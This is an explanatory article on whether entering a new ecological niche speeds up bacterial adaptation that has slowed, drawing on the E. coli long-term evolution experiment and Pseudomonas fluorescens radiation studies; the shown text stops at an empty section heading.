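# Do new ecological niches restart adaptation that has slowed?

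## How adaptation slows and what a new niche could change

Adaptation is the process by which natural selection increases a population's fitness, its ability to survive and reproduce in its surroundings. In asexual microbes, adaptation depends on new mutations. Most mutations have no effect or are harmful, but a few speed up growth, and the descendants of a cell with such a mutation can displace the rest of the population. Bacteria go through several generations a day, so biologists can watch them adapt in the laboratory. In a constant environment, fitness typically rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

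As adaptation slows, a population may split into types that live in different ways, or one lineage may start to use a resource that the others do not. Researchers disagree about whether such a step makes adaptation fast again, and the answer depends partly on what they measure.

### The slowdown in twelve flasks

The longest record comes from the long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, which the microbiologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The daily routine, which Lenski describes in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, has hardly changed. A researcher moves 0.1 ml of each culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, a hundredfold dilution. The bacteria then grow until they have used up the glucose, when each flask again holds about 500 million cells. This hundredfold regrowth takes log₂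 100, or about 6.64, doublings, so the populations go through that many generations a day. Each population descends from a single cell of the same strain and receives no genes from outside, so every difference that appears arose by mutation in the flask.

The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that the team froze the samples of generation 82,500 in November 2025. An uninterrupted year of transfers adds about 2,400 generations. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* notes that when the experiment reached generation 80,000, one of the twelve populations was 2,500 generations behind and another was 500 behind, because past contamination had forced the researchers to go back to earlier samples.

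Those samples are what make the experiment so useful here. Frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its distant descendants. They count both types at the start and at the end, with the help of a harmless genetic marker that gives the two types colonies of different colours. Relative fitness is the growth rate of one type divided by that of its competitor in the same culture:

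w = ln(final ÷ initial number of the evolved type) ÷ ln(final ÷ initial number of the ancestor)

Both final numbers are corrected for dilution. A value of 1 means the ancestor and the evolved type multiply by the same factor. A value of 1.48 means that, when an equal mixture of the two regrows a hundredfold, the ancestor multiplies about 32-fold and the evolved type about 168-fold.

That value, 1.48, was the average of the twelve populations after 10,000 generations. Most of the gain had come early. *Dynamics of adaptation and diversification* (Lenski and Travisano, 1994) reported that fitness rose quickly for about 2,000 generations and was "nearly static" over the last 5,000, a reading that later data overturned. The book version (Lenski and Travisano, 1995) reports that relative fitness increased by 0.108 per thousand generations between generations 1,000 and 2,000, but by only 0.008 per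 thousand between generations 5,000 and 10,000. The later rate had a standard error of 0.004, so it was hard to distinguish from zero.

Adaptation slowed greatly but did not stop. It had appeared to stop because earlier measurements were not precise enough to detect the remaining gains. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using an already evolved strain as the competitor so that small differences would show. Average fitness rose by another 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, following a curve close to a power law, which keeps flattening but has no upper limit.

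### Why the gains shrink

Lenski and Travisano's calculations rule out a shortage of mutations as the reason adaptation slowed. Each population went through about 7.5 × 10¹¹ cell divisions in 10,000 generations, at roughly 0.0025 mutations per division, or about two billion mutations in total. The *E. coli* genome allows some 15 million different single-letter changes, so each one occurred more than a hundred times per population on average. Chance eliminates most new mutations while they are still rare, but a single-letter change with a large benefit would have had many opportunities to spread. Lenski and Travisano concluded that the bacteria had "run out of ways" to become much better adapted, because big improvements either did not exist or needed several changes at once, with harmful intermediate steps.

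The pace of adaptation depends on the distribution of fitness effects, which describes how many of the mutations open to a lineage help or harm it, and by how much. The ancestor had not lived under this daily cycle of feast and starvation before, so many beneficial mutations were available to it. Each one that spreads through the population leaves one fewer beneficial mutation available and adds a harmful one, its reversal.

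Gains also shrink because beneficial mutations tend to give smaller advantages in fitter lineages, even when the mutation is the same. This tendency, called diminishing returns, does not always hold. In the data of Lenski and colleagues, the population with the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 gained the least over the next 20,000 generations, although diminishing returns would predict the largest gain. The researchers suggest that its earlier mutations had left it with little room for improvement.

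The supply of useful mutations can also partly refill without any outside change. *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory* shows how, using a mathematical model of the LTEE. In the model, each mutation that spreads slightly alters the effects of the others, so some slightly harmful mutations become slightly helpful, and vice versa. Because harmful mutations have accumulated among those still available, more mutations become helpful than become harmful. Their benefits are small, however, which is consistent with a population that keeps improving very slowly.

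### What a niche adds

A niche is a resource, place or time of growth that a type of organism can exploit. Even a flask with one sugar may contain several niches. For example, one type may grow fast while glucose is plentiful, and another may survive on what other cells excrete after the glucose is gone. Growing on substances that another type releases is called cross-feeding.

Ecological opportunity exists where a niche has no well-adapted competitor in it. The LTEE medium offers such a niche because it contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. No population could eat the citrate in the presence of oxygen until one evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations. An ecotype is a lineage within a population that occupies its own niche and persists beside the others. An adaptive radiation occurs when one lineage splits rapidly into several types, each adapted to a different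 niche. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* undergoes one within days in an unshaken flask.

Ecotypes usually coexist through negative frequency dependence, in which a type does better when rare than when common. Without some such mechanism, the fitter type would take over. A type that feeds on by-products, for instance, grows well when most of its neighbours are producers and poorly when most are also scavengers. Lenski tried to keep such interactions out of the LTEE because they complicate every fitness measurement. He chose a medium with a single limiting sugar, at a concentration low enough to keep by-products dilute. The interactions still arose in at least some, and perhaps most, of the populations for part of their history. Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* describes two lineages in one flask that have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations.

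A new niche can speed up adaptation because it changes which mutations are useful. A lineage that has exhausted the large improvements for fast growth on glucose may still have large improvements to make on another nutrient, as the ancestor did on glucose at the start of the experiment. Lenski and Travisano cite two studies in which researchers moved evolved LTEE bacteria to a different temperature or a different limiting nutrient. Adaptation sped up in both. This suggests that adaptation slows largely because a lineage already fits its surroundings, and that the lineage can still improve rapidly in new ones.

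But in those studies the experimenter moved the whole population and left it no alternative. A lineage that evolves its own way into a niche starts small, must at first survive there with the genes it already has, and may face competitors. Lenski and Travisano also looked for spontaneous bursts of rapid evolution in populations that had almost stopped changing. They found no compelling case in twelve populations over 10,000 generations, but acknowledged that this might not be enough to catch a rare event.

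### Three meanings of renewal

If a lineage in one of the flasks becomes a specialist, "renewal" could mean that fitness in the old environment then rises faster. To detect this, researchers compete samples from before and after the split against the same ancestor in the standard medium and check whether the fitness curve steepens.

Measuring whether a specialist gains fitness faster within its new niche requires competing it against its own recent ancestors in the conditions of that niche. The other ecotype must be present in a known proportion, because the result depends on how common each type is. Lenski and colleagues explain why this measurement can differ from a comparison with the distant ancestor. Interactions between coexisting types favour mutations that help against immediate competitors, and these mutations need not produce steady gains against the distant ancestor. For example,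 a scavenger that becomes twice as good at taking up its neighbour's waste has gained a great deal in its own niche, but might show no gain in a flask without that neighbour.

The term "renewed adaptation" is best reserved for cases where a lineage starts gaining fitness faster after it enters a new niche, with fitness measured in that niche.

Some evidence for "renewal" is continued turnover of mutations, which is not a measure of either kind of fitness. Researchers observe turnover by repeatedly sequencing whole populations, as the LTEE team did every 500 generations through generation 60,000, and tracking which mutations spread and which vanish. Turnover shows that a population is still changing genetically, but not how much fitter it is becoming, because mutations with no effect on fitness can spread when they sit in the same genome as a useful one.

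Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers, describes a recent example in a post for Barrick's *LTEE Updates* (2025). At generation 80,000, one population produced a single red colony among about a hundred white ones. By 80,500 the colours were roughly equal, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. The mutation behind the colour is neutral in the LTEE medium, so Morton inferred that it had spread along with one or more unidentified beneficial mutations. Sequencing would show a complete takeover, but only a competition experiment could show whether the fitness gain behind it was 5% or 0.5%.

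Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, point out that common measures of fitness give different results, which can change the conclusions drawn from head-to-head competitions. To show that adaptation sped up after a split, researchers therefore need to use the same measure, competitor and conditions before and after it.

### A worked illustration

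A simple formula shows what a new niche would have to offer. Take a population of N cells in which beneficial mutations arise at rate U per cell per generation, each raising fitness by s. Then NU such mutations appear every generation. Nearly all of them die out by accident while only a few cells carry them, and the chance that one survives is about 2s. A successful mutation therefore comes along once every 1/(2NUs) generations, the waiting time derived in *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009). Since each success adds s, the speed of adaptation is

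v ≈ 2NUs²

A mutation with a larger benefit, s, is more likely to survive and increases fitness more once it has spread. Halving s therefore cuts the speed of adaptation to a quarter, whereas halving the population only cuts it in half.

In this example with invented numbers, the first mutation raises fitness by 10%, and each later gain is 80% of the one before. After ten mutations, the next gain is 10% × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.07%, and the population adapts at roughly 1/87 of its initial speed. A lineage with 10% of the cells then enters a new niche where the available gains are 6%, while U stays the same for all cells.

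| | Share of cells | Gain per mutation | Speed, in units of 2NU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage in the new niche | 10% | 6% | 0.1 × 0.06² = 0.00036 |
| Lineage left behind | 90% | 1.07% | 0.9 × 0.0107² ≈ 0.000104 |

The small lineage adapts about 3.5 times as fast as the large one, despite having a ninth of its cells. If its gains were about 3.2%, the two would adapt equally fast. A new niche therefore has to offer considerably larger improvements than the old one for a small lineage to adapt faster, and a lineage with 1% of the cells would need larger ones still. Adaptation in the new niche also slows. If gains there shrink by the same rule, they fall to 3.1% after three mutations, and the lineage adapts at about a quarter of its initial speed.

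The formula holds only when beneficial mutations are so rare that one finishes spreading before the next starts, which requires N × ln N × U to be far below 1. The LTEE is far from meeting this condition. Even at its smallest, just after the daily dilution, each population has about 5 million cells, so the formula would require far fewer than one cell division in 77 million to produce a beneficial mutation. At the overall mutation rate that Lenski and Travisano used, that means far fewer than one in 190,000 mutations could be beneficial, but Lenski reports that beneficial mutations are abundant.

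In a population this large, several useful mutations spread at once in different lineages. The cells are asexual and cannot combine these mutations, so most disappear as a better one spreads, a process called clonal interference. Its effect is easy to see in the populations where damage to DNA repair raised the mutation rate about a hundredfold. By the formula, they should adapt a hundred times as fast. Lenski and colleagues found that the three such populations gained an average of 5.9% in fitness between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the six others gained 4.7%. Harmful mutations and diminishing returns probably also slow the three, but their advantage is far short of a hundredfold.

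The figure of 3.5 therefore does not apply to the LTEE. No simple formula replaces 2NUs² either, because the speed of adaptation under clonal interference has no simple closed-form solution, even if every beneficial mutation has the same effect (*Population Genetics and Evolution*, 2018). According to *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation* (2013), speed rises only slowly with population size and mutation rate, and how slowly depends on the distribution of fitness effects. A small population would then probably handicap a new specialist less than the illustration implies, and the size of its available gains would matter more, though only experiments can settle this.

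### Three competing views

One view is that open niches renew adaptation, because a lineage that enters one can again make large improvements. Another is that niches fill up, and that lineages well adapted to one way of life lose the ability to take up others. The third is that adaptation continues without a new niche, through ever smaller improvements to the old way of life.

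## The case for open niches: Pseudomonas fluorescens in still and shaken flasks

The best-known evidence that open niches drive adaptation comes from the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Origin and maintenance of diversity*, the biologist Paul Rainey became interested in the mid-1980s in how *Pseudomonas* bacteria diversified in still broth. About a decade later he noticed that they diversified only where the broth had spatial structure, and he began to see this as a response to ecological opportunity, a miniature adaptive radiation. He and Michael Travisano, Lenski's co-author on the early LTEE papers, based an experiment on this observation and published it in 1998.

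### One clone in two kinds of flask

Rainey and Travisano started every population from a single cell of the strain SBW25, in 6 ml of nutrient-rich broth in a 25-ml glass flask. They shook some flasks and left the others standing. Shaking spreads oxygen and nutrients evenly, so the same way of life works everywhere in the flask. In a standing flask, the growing cells soon use up the dissolved oxygen, and more enters only from the air above. The surface, the liquid and the bottom become different habitats. Because the broth, the temperature and the founding genotype were the same, the main difference between the two treatments was the number of niches.

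Every 24 hours, the researchers emptied three flasks of each kind, spread samples on agar plates and sorted at least 100 colonies per flask by shape. Colony shape is heritable in this strain and corresponds to where in the flask the cells live. The ancestor forms smooth colonies and lives in the liquid. The "wrinkly spreader" forms wrinkled colonies and grows as a mat on the surface. The "fuzzy spreader" forms large, spreading colonies, and in 1998 appeared to live at the bottom.

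The standing flasks contained many colony types after three days and were still diverse after ten. The same three types came to dominate in every standing flask, in much the same order. In the shaken flasks, Rainey and Travisano found only smooth colonies. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* attributes the difference to the gradients that form in still broth, which allowed ecotypes with different preferences to flourish.

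A sample of 100 colonies has about a 37% chance of missing a type that makes up 1% of the population, and about a 5% chance of missing one that makes up 3%. The shaken flasks therefore had no common specialists with a distinctive colony shape, but they may have contained rare ones, or types that differed in diet but looked alike on a plate.

Rainey and Travisano also tested whether the diversity in the standing flasks was a passing phase, in which one successful mutant was replacing another. They let ten populations diversify for a week, then used about 40,000 cells from each to start two new flasks, one standing and one shaken. Over the next two weeks, the standing populations stayed diverse and the shaken ones lost most of their diversity. When the researchers returned shaken populations to standing flasks, the diversity came back. Selection was therefore maintaining several types in the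 standing flasks, which had several niches, and removing all but one in the shaken flasks, which had a single niche.

### Rare types invade common ones

If each type is best in its own niche, it should spread when it is rare. Three types give six combinations of a rare invader and a common resident. Rainey and Travisano tested each combination by mixing invader and resident at about 1 to 100 and letting them compete for seven days, using 24 independently evolved wrinkly spreaders and 24 fuzzy spreaders.

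A week is long enough for the common type to produce new specialists, which would look like successful invaders. The researchers therefore marked some strains by deleting a gene for making the vitamin pantothenate, so that they could tell the two competitors' descendants apart. The deletion had no discernible effect on fitness in these flasks.

The rare type spread in five of the six combinations, with a median relative fitness between 1.46 and 2.20. At a relative fitness of 1.5, the ratio of rare to common type rises from 1:100 to 1:10 while the common type multiplies a hundredfold. In the sixth combination, the fuzzy spreader failed to invade a population of wrinkly spreaders.

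These results show negative frequency dependence in two of the three pairs. Wrinkly spreaders and smooth cells each grow faster than the other when rare, so there must be a mixture at which both grow equally fast. If chance moves the population away from that mixture, the type that has become rarer grows faster and moves it back. The same holds for smooth cells and fuzzy spreaders. Wrinkly spreaders, however, can invade fuzzy spreaders but not the reverse, so the fuzzy type would probably be outcompeted if only those two were present. Rainey and Travisano thought the fuzzy type persisted because of the balance between the other two.

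### How the surface mat forms and fails

The wrinkly spreader shows how a single mutation can give access to a niche. Its cells produce large amounts of a cellulose-like substance that glues them to each other and to the glass. Daughter cells stay attached, forming a mat that spreads across the broth's surface, where the cells get oxygen from the air and nutrients from the broth. *Wrinkly-Spreader Fitness in the Two-Dimensional Agar Plate Microcosm* reports that the mat covers 3.8 cm² and is 1 to 1.5 mm deep, so it takes up only 6 to 10% of the broth's volume.

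Wrinkly spreaders do better when they are rare because, as they become common, their mat grows too heavy to support itself and sinks, which takes its cells away from the oxygen.

The ancestor also helps the mat form. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *No lone winners* (2026) reports that researchers used microscopy and mathematical modelling to find that ancestral cells colonise the surface temporarily and change conditions there in ways that help mutants establish themselves. As the ancestors disperse, many different mat-forming mutants can move in together, so a single flask contains several successful lineages. The institute adds that these mutants typically fail without the ancestor. This is hard to reconcile with *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways* (2015), in which Lind, Farr and Rainey built strains with single wrinkly mutations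 and saw all of them colonise the surface within 24 hours. The starting conditions may have differed.

The fuzzy spreader's niche differs from the one the 1998 experiment suggested. Ferguson, Bertels and Rainey (2013), in *Adaptive Divergence in Experimental Populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens. V*, filmed the flasks at five- or ten-minute intervals. The fuzzy cells gathered at the surface in rafts that were too flimsy to form a mat. These rafts repeatedly sank to the bottom and formed again. Fuzzy and wrinkly spreaders therefore use overlapping parts of the flask, which may help explain why a rare fuzzy spreader cannot invade an established mat. The evidence for coexistence still stands, but researchers can easily misjudge a niche if they infer it from where they find the cells.

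### Many mutations lead to the same niche

Wrinkly spreaders appear in almost every standing flask because many different mutations can produce them. A small signalling molecule, cyclic-di-GMP, controls how much cellulose the cell makes. Enzymes called diguanylate cyclases make this molecule, and other parts of the cell normally inhibit several of these enzymes. A mutation that removes this inhibition leaves the enzyme permanently on. The level of cyclic-di-GMP rises, the cell overproduces cellulose, and its descendants stick together.

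Researchers first traced the wrinkly type to mutations in *wspF*, a gene for one of these brakes. *Adaptive divergence in experimental populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens. IV* (2009) added two more pathways, Aws and Mws. All 26 wrinkly spreaders analysed in that paper had mutations in one of the three pathways, although the genome contains 39 genes that probably code for diguanylate cyclases.

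Lind and colleagues deleted all three pathways to see what would happen without these routes. The deletions did not harm the smooth type. They started 200 standing flasks with the altered strain, and after six days 91 contained wrinkly spreaders, whereas all flasks started with the normal ancestor contain them after three. The mutants had reached the surface by 13 new routes. Ten needed one mutation, and three needed two or more. Some mutations increased a gene's activity, and others fused a gene to its neighbour. Most of the new types were about as fit as the familiar ones. They are normally rare because few mutations can produce them, whereas many different mutations can disable a brake and produce the familiar types.

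*Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* estimates that about 500 different mutations in 16 genes can produce a wrinkly spreader. At the mutation rate that Lenski and Travisano used for *E. coli*, any particular single-letter change arises about once in six billion cell divisions. A standing flask reaches about ten billion cells, so if *P. fluorescens* mutates at a similar rate, roughly 800 wrinkly mutants arise as the population grows to that size. A flask a hundredth of the size would produce about eight, so chance would affect the outcome much more. Rainey and Travisano did find that diversification was far less predictable in flasks that small.

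Some niches are harder to enter. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes 1,000 yeast populations, of which only about 10% split into a type that clings to the container wall and one that grows at the bottom. The LTEE bacteria took tens of thousands of generations to evolve growth on citrate. *A Mechanistic Explanation Linking Adaptive Mutation, Niche Change, and Fitness Advantage* suggests that SBW25 was predisposed to colonise the surface because it had accumulated many diguanylate cyclases long before the flask experiments. *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* reports that wrinkly spreaders also evolved in two other *Pseudomonas* species that do not have all three of the pathways responsible for about 99% of wrinkly mutants in *P. fluorescens*.

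### How much a lineage gains by entering

The size of the gain is perhaps the best argument for the view that open niches renew adaptation. Lind and colleagues mixed wrinkly mutants with about a hundred times as many ancestral cells and left the flasks standing for 48 hours. They calculated the advantage per generation as

s = ln(final ratio ÷ initial ratio) ÷ number of generations

where the ratio is the number of mutants divided by the number of ancestors. For types with a single mutation, s was between 0.28 and 0.59, so the ratio rose by 32 to 80% in each generation. Dividing s by ln 2 and adding 1 gives an approximate relative fitness of 1.40 to 1.85. The LTEE populations took 10,000 generations and many mutations to reach an average of 1.48.

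The two figures come from different species and different media. The wrinkly spreaders also had their advantage while they were rare, and it shrinks as the surface fills up, whereas an LTEE population keeps its gain when it makes up the whole flask. Still, few mutations that merely improve an existing way of life have effects this large, and a lineage that gets such a mutation has adapted a great deal in a single step.

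The evidence is less clear about what happens after a lineage reaches the surface. Lind and colleagues let 13 of the reconstructed wrinkly types compete one-to-one with one of the fittest known wrinkly spreaders. Seven did worse, and only one did significantly better, with an advantage of 0.039 per generation. The differences between lineages already at the surface are thus much smaller than the gain from reaching it. However, these strains represent alternative ways of colonizing the surface, so the comparison does not show how quickly any one of them would continue to improve.

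The smooth cells that stay in the liquid adapt too. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* reports that many smooth types had mutations in the same gene, which is probably involved in sensing chemicals. Recurrent mutations in one gene usually mean that selection favours them. A proper test of renewed adaptation would therefore have to compare how fast the smooth cells and the specialist improve.

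### Mixed foods and potting compost

In an experiment published in 2005, researchers grew *P. fluorescens* in a spatially uniform medium with a complex mixture of nutrients, which offered the bacteria different foods but not different places to live. Each population began with two genetically matching clones and evolved into a diverse community. Its types differed in metabolic traits that affect how they take up resources, and their competitive ability depended on how common they were, as expected if they ate different foods.

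This result appears to conflict with the uniform colonies in Rainey and Travisano's shaken flasks. The medium and the measurements may each partly explain the difference, since colony shape is a poor guide to which nutrients the bacteria use. Either way, spatial structure is only one source of ecological opportunity.

*E. coli* also diversifies into distinct types when several nutrients are available. *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli* found that separate populations evolved in parallel in every trait it examined except frequency dependence. The types that emerge can thus be predictable even when the interactions that let them coexist are unpredictable.

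If unused niches drive diversification, a competitor should slow it. In experiments, diversification did slow when *E. coli* and *P. fluorescens* grew in the same flasks. But a second species also takes up food and space, which can leave fewer cells in which new mutations can arise.

Van Houte, Padfield and colleagues (2020) used the most natural setting, compost, in *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium*. They put SBW25 into six dishes of sterile potting compost and six shaken vials of compost mixed with water. About every six days, they moved a third of each population to fresh material. After 48 days, or at least 12 generations, they took ten clones from each population and tested how well they grew on a panel of carbon sources.

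The clones from intact compost had specialised more, with some growing best on one set of substances and others on another. The compost populations also seemed to have adapted further. Competing with the ancestor in the environment where they had evolved, they scored 1.90, compared with 1.36 for the populations from the watery mix. Their advantage was largely specific to intact compost, since they scored only 1.17 in the mix. They also had a median of 2.5 detected mutations, compared with 1 in the mix.

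This is weaker evidence that more niches mean faster adaptation than it first appears, because the fitness scores are not growth-rate ratios like those in the LTEE. Van Houte and colleagues describe them as equivalent, but their formula gives the factor by which the ratio of evolved to ancestral cells changed over seven days. A score of 1.90 means that an equal mixture ended up with 1.9 evolved cells for every ancestral cell. If the bacteria went through more generations per week in compost, the score would be higher there even if the advantage per generation were the same.

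Van Houte and colleagues note other complications. The compost populations were about 2.75 times as large in total, so more mutations arose in them and selection was more efficient. Mutations that help in compost may also be more common than mutations that help in a watery mix. The evidence that varied surroundings produce specialists is therefore stronger than the evidence that such surroundings speed up adaptation.

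### Niches that keep reopening

In all these experiments, the researchers' setup created the niches, but evolving types can also create niches for each other. Cells that don't produce cellulose can live in a mat of wrinkly spreaders. Those cells use up oxygen in the liquid, which again favours mutants that can build a mat at the surface. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* describes the surface and the oxygen-poor liquid below the mat as interlinked niches with quite different selective pressures. If each new type opens a niche for the next, ecological opportunity can continue after the first few niches are full.

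In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey used this cycle to test whether lineages could become better at switching. They set up four groups of eight lineages, all starting with mat-forming cells. Each lineage repeatedly had six days to produce a mutant that made no cellulose, then three days to produce a new mat-former. A single colony of the required type founded the next flask. If a lineage failed to produce a colony of that type, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a surviving lineage.

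One group died out after 48 switches. In two others, the lineages that took over had damaged DNA repair, which raised their overall mutation rate 300- to 350-fold. The remaining group evolved a higher mutation rate at one regulatory gene, where a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start became duplicated. The machinery that copies DNA tends to slip at such repeats and add or drop a copy, which turns the gene off or on and switches the cell between the two ways of life. With five extra copies, the rate of these errors in that gene was more than 10,000 times the ancestral rate. Where switches occurred through this sequence, the share of lineages that died out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

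The easier switching also seems to have helped lineages improve in other ways. During the six-day phases, 19 of 91 switches through the repeated sequence (21%) came with additional mutations, compared with 10 of 167 switches through other mutations (6%). Barnett and colleagues propose that a lineage that switches early has more time to adapt to the rest of its surroundings. They tested some of the additional mutations against each lineage's immediate ancestors. In one lineage, a first mutation raised the fitness of mat-forming cells by about 10% and a second by roughly another 30%. A later pair lowered the fitness of mat-formers by about 10% but raised that of cells without cellulose by about 5%. Several others had no detectable effect.

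These measurements fit the definition of renewed adaptation better than anything in the 1998 experiment, because they compare a lineage with its recent ancestors in a particular niche. They also show that a lineage can still make large gains after many rounds of evolution. The founders already had an average of nine mutations from an earlier experiment, and the lineage with the 10% and 30% gains had switched more than 40 times. But Barnett and colleagues did not measure how fast fitness was rising before and after each switch. The lineages had also never spent long in a constant environment, and the researchers enforced the switching by discarding every lineage that failed to switch. They call this regime contrived, although they expect similar pressures on bacteria that must repeatedly evade a host's immune system.

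### The ancestor was new to the flask

The main weakness of the *P. fluorescens* evidence on whether new niches restart slowed adaptation is that the starting strain, SBW25, had no long history of evolution in broth. It came from the leaf of a sugar beet that grew near Oxford in 1989. Like the LTEE ancestor at the start of that experiment, it could still improve greatly without entering a new niche. A flask that starts with one cell reaches ten billion cells after only about 33 doublings, so the wrinkly spreaders appeared long before adaptation to the broth could have slowed.

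Rainey and Travisano's experiment shows that open niches cause a lineage to split, and the later measurements show that the first step into a niche can be very large. Neither result shows whether a lineage that has nearly stopped improving would speed up again. The populations that diversified again after shaking had spent weeks at most in shaken flasks, and a few specialists may have survived there unnoticed.

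A direct test would keep *P. fluorescens* in shaken flasks until its fitness had almost levelled off, then leave some of the flasks standing. Researchers would compare how fast the mat-formers improve at the surface with the last gains in the shaken broth. Rainey's group has prepared a longer experiment, with a constant supply of nutrients and DNA barcodes to follow individual lineages for weeks, but the experiment also starts with the ancestral strain. Long adaptation may change the ability to diversify, and *P. fluorescens* lines that had first adapted to their conditions diversified less readily.

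## The case that niches fill up and adapted lineages stop diversifying

A new niche can renew adaptation only if a lineage enters it, and well-adapted lineages may often fail to do so. Another type may already occupy the niche, or the lineage may be so adapted to its current niche that switching would lower its fitness. A specialist that does enter may later lose out to a competitor that has improved faster in general ways. On this view, lineages diversify mainly in an early burst, before they become well adapted and the niches fill up.

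Most of the evidence comes from experiments in still broth, like the one in which Rainey and Travisano saw smooth *P. fluorescens* cells give rise to wrinkly and fuzzy spreaders in 1998. Later experiments mainly count how many types evolve under different conditions. These counts show whether lineages enter new niches, but not how fast they improve once there.

### Adapted lines that split less

Buckling, Wills and Colegrave (2003), in *Adaptation limits diversification of experimental bacterial populations*, tested whether adapting to one niche makes it harder for a lineage to split into others. They let *P. fluorescens* evolve in laboratory flasks, then took the most numerous genotypes and gave each one the chance to diversify on its own. Fitness rose over time, but the ability to diversify fell greatly. Each genotype started alone, so it faced no competition from specialists in the old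 population.

Buckling and colleagues ruled out two explanations with further experiments. The first was that the successful genotypes had become generalists, which grow well everywhere in the flask and so leave little for a specialist to exploit. The second was that the genotypes had become less evolvable, for example because they produced specialist mutants less readily. The most likely remaining explanation is that specialist mutants still arose but did worse than their well-adapted parents.

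Biologists often explain this with a fitness landscape, in which each point is a genotype, its neighbours differ from it by one mutation, and height represents fitness. A smooth landscape has a single peak that a lineage can climb from anywhere, while a rugged one has several peaks separated by valleys. A poorly adapted ancestor starts on low ground, where several different mutations lead upwards, so its descendants can climb different peaks. Once a lineage has climbed one peak, the mutation that would have led its ancestor towards another peak lowers fitness instead. To reach that other peak, the lineage would have to pass through less fit intermediates, which selection removes.

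Knope, Forde and Fukami (2012), in *Evolutionary History, Immigration History, and the Extent of Diversification in Community Assembly*, estimated roughly how long the loss takes. They kept six lines of *P. fluorescens* in still broth, three of them with a virus that kills the bacteria, and moved 1% of each culture to fresh broth every 48 hours. They took smooth cells from each line after about 10 generations and again after about 100. They put these cells in new flasks either alone, a day before a marked ancestral competitor, or a day after it. They made daily counts for ten days, using 360 flasks in total.

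Most of the evolved genotypes diversified more when they arrived before the competitor. The exception was the group that had adapted for 100 generations without the virus, which diversified little whether it arrived first or second. All the test flasks contained the virus, but unfamiliarity with it does not seem to fully explain this result, because the lines that had adapted for 10 generations without the virus still diversified more when they arrived first. The lines that had lived with the virus for 100 generations kept more of their ability to diversify than those that had spent 100 generations without it. They had probably adapted less to the broth, because the virus killed many cells and selected for resistance.

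A hundred generations is very few compared with the LTEE, and a simple example with invented numbers suggests why the loss is surprising. An ancestral cell has a fitness of 1 in the liquid, and a wrinkly mutation raises that to 1.5 at an uncrowded surface. The lineage then adapts to the liquid until its fitness there is 1.6. If the whole improvement also helps at the surface, an adapted wrinkly mutant has a fitness of 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 and still beats its parent. If none of it helps there, the mutant stays at 1.5 and loses. The mutant needs only a ninth of the improvement to carry over to match its parent.

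The result probably can't be explained only by gains in the liquid failing to carry over to the mat. The smooth cells would have had to improve by about half in 100 generations before forming a mat at the surface stopped being an advantage, whereas the LTEE populations took 10,000 generations to gain an average of 48%. The species and media differ, but the gap is large. More likely, some mutations that help in the liquid reduce the benefit of forming a mat, as a rugged landscape implies.

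### One resident is enough

Niches can also close because other types occupy them. In theory, residents could help or hurt a newcomer's chances. They take up niches, but they may also create new ones, or compete so strongly that the newcomer has to find another way to live. Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007) set out to measure the net effect in *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*.

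They collected six smooth, six wrinkly and six fuzzy clones, each from a separate radiation, and built 63 resident communities of one to six clones. Six further flasks had no residents. They added the undiversified ancestor to every flask as an invader and left the flasks standing for three days. In flasks with residents, the invader started at a hundredth of their density. The residents could not make the vitamin pantothenate, so only the invader's descendants grew on plates without it. The researchers sorted 100 of those colonies from each flask by shape.

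The more niches the residents occupied, the fewer new types the invader produced. Wrinkly residents had by far the strongest effect. The invader evolved wrinkly types in 30 of the 36 flasks without wrinkly residents and in none of the 33 flasks with them. Adding more resident types to the same niche made no further difference. Including residents, flasks that began with the invader alone averaged 5.3 types, and those that began with one wrinkly resident averaged 2.3.

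The invader's diversification depended more on which residents lived at the surface than on how many competitors it had. In the thirty flasks that contained only smooth or fuzzy residents, the residents also outnumbered the invader a hundredfold at the start, yet the invader evolved wrinkly types in at least 24 of them. This is evidence against the possible objection that residents limited diversification simply by keeping the invader's population small, so that fewer mutations arose in it.

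Wrinkly residents prevented the invader from evolving either wrinkly or fuzzy types, while fuzzy residents blocked only new fuzzy types. This asymmetry matches the 1998 competition experiments, in which only one of the two types could invade the other.

Brockhurst and colleagues point out that three days capture only the first burst of a radiation. Over longer periods, residents may evolve by-products that others can eat, and in richer ecosystems they may attract predators and parasites, each with its own way of living.

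Experiments with other species give more mixed results. According to *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens*, Gómez and Buckling found that natural microbial communities restricted the diversification of *P. fluorescens*, but Jousset and colleagues found that competition between closely related strains promoted it. *Interspecific Niche Competition Increases Morphological Diversity in Multi-Species Microbial Communities* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes growing *P. fluorescens* with different combinations of four other species. The more diverse the competitors, the more types *P. fluorescens* produced. Diverse communities were more likely to include a species that shared a niche with the strongest *P. fluorescens* type, and this competitor kept that type from crowding out the rest. A species that fills one niche can therefore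 keep a neighbouring niche open if it suppresses a type that would otherwise exclude the others.

### A six-hour difference

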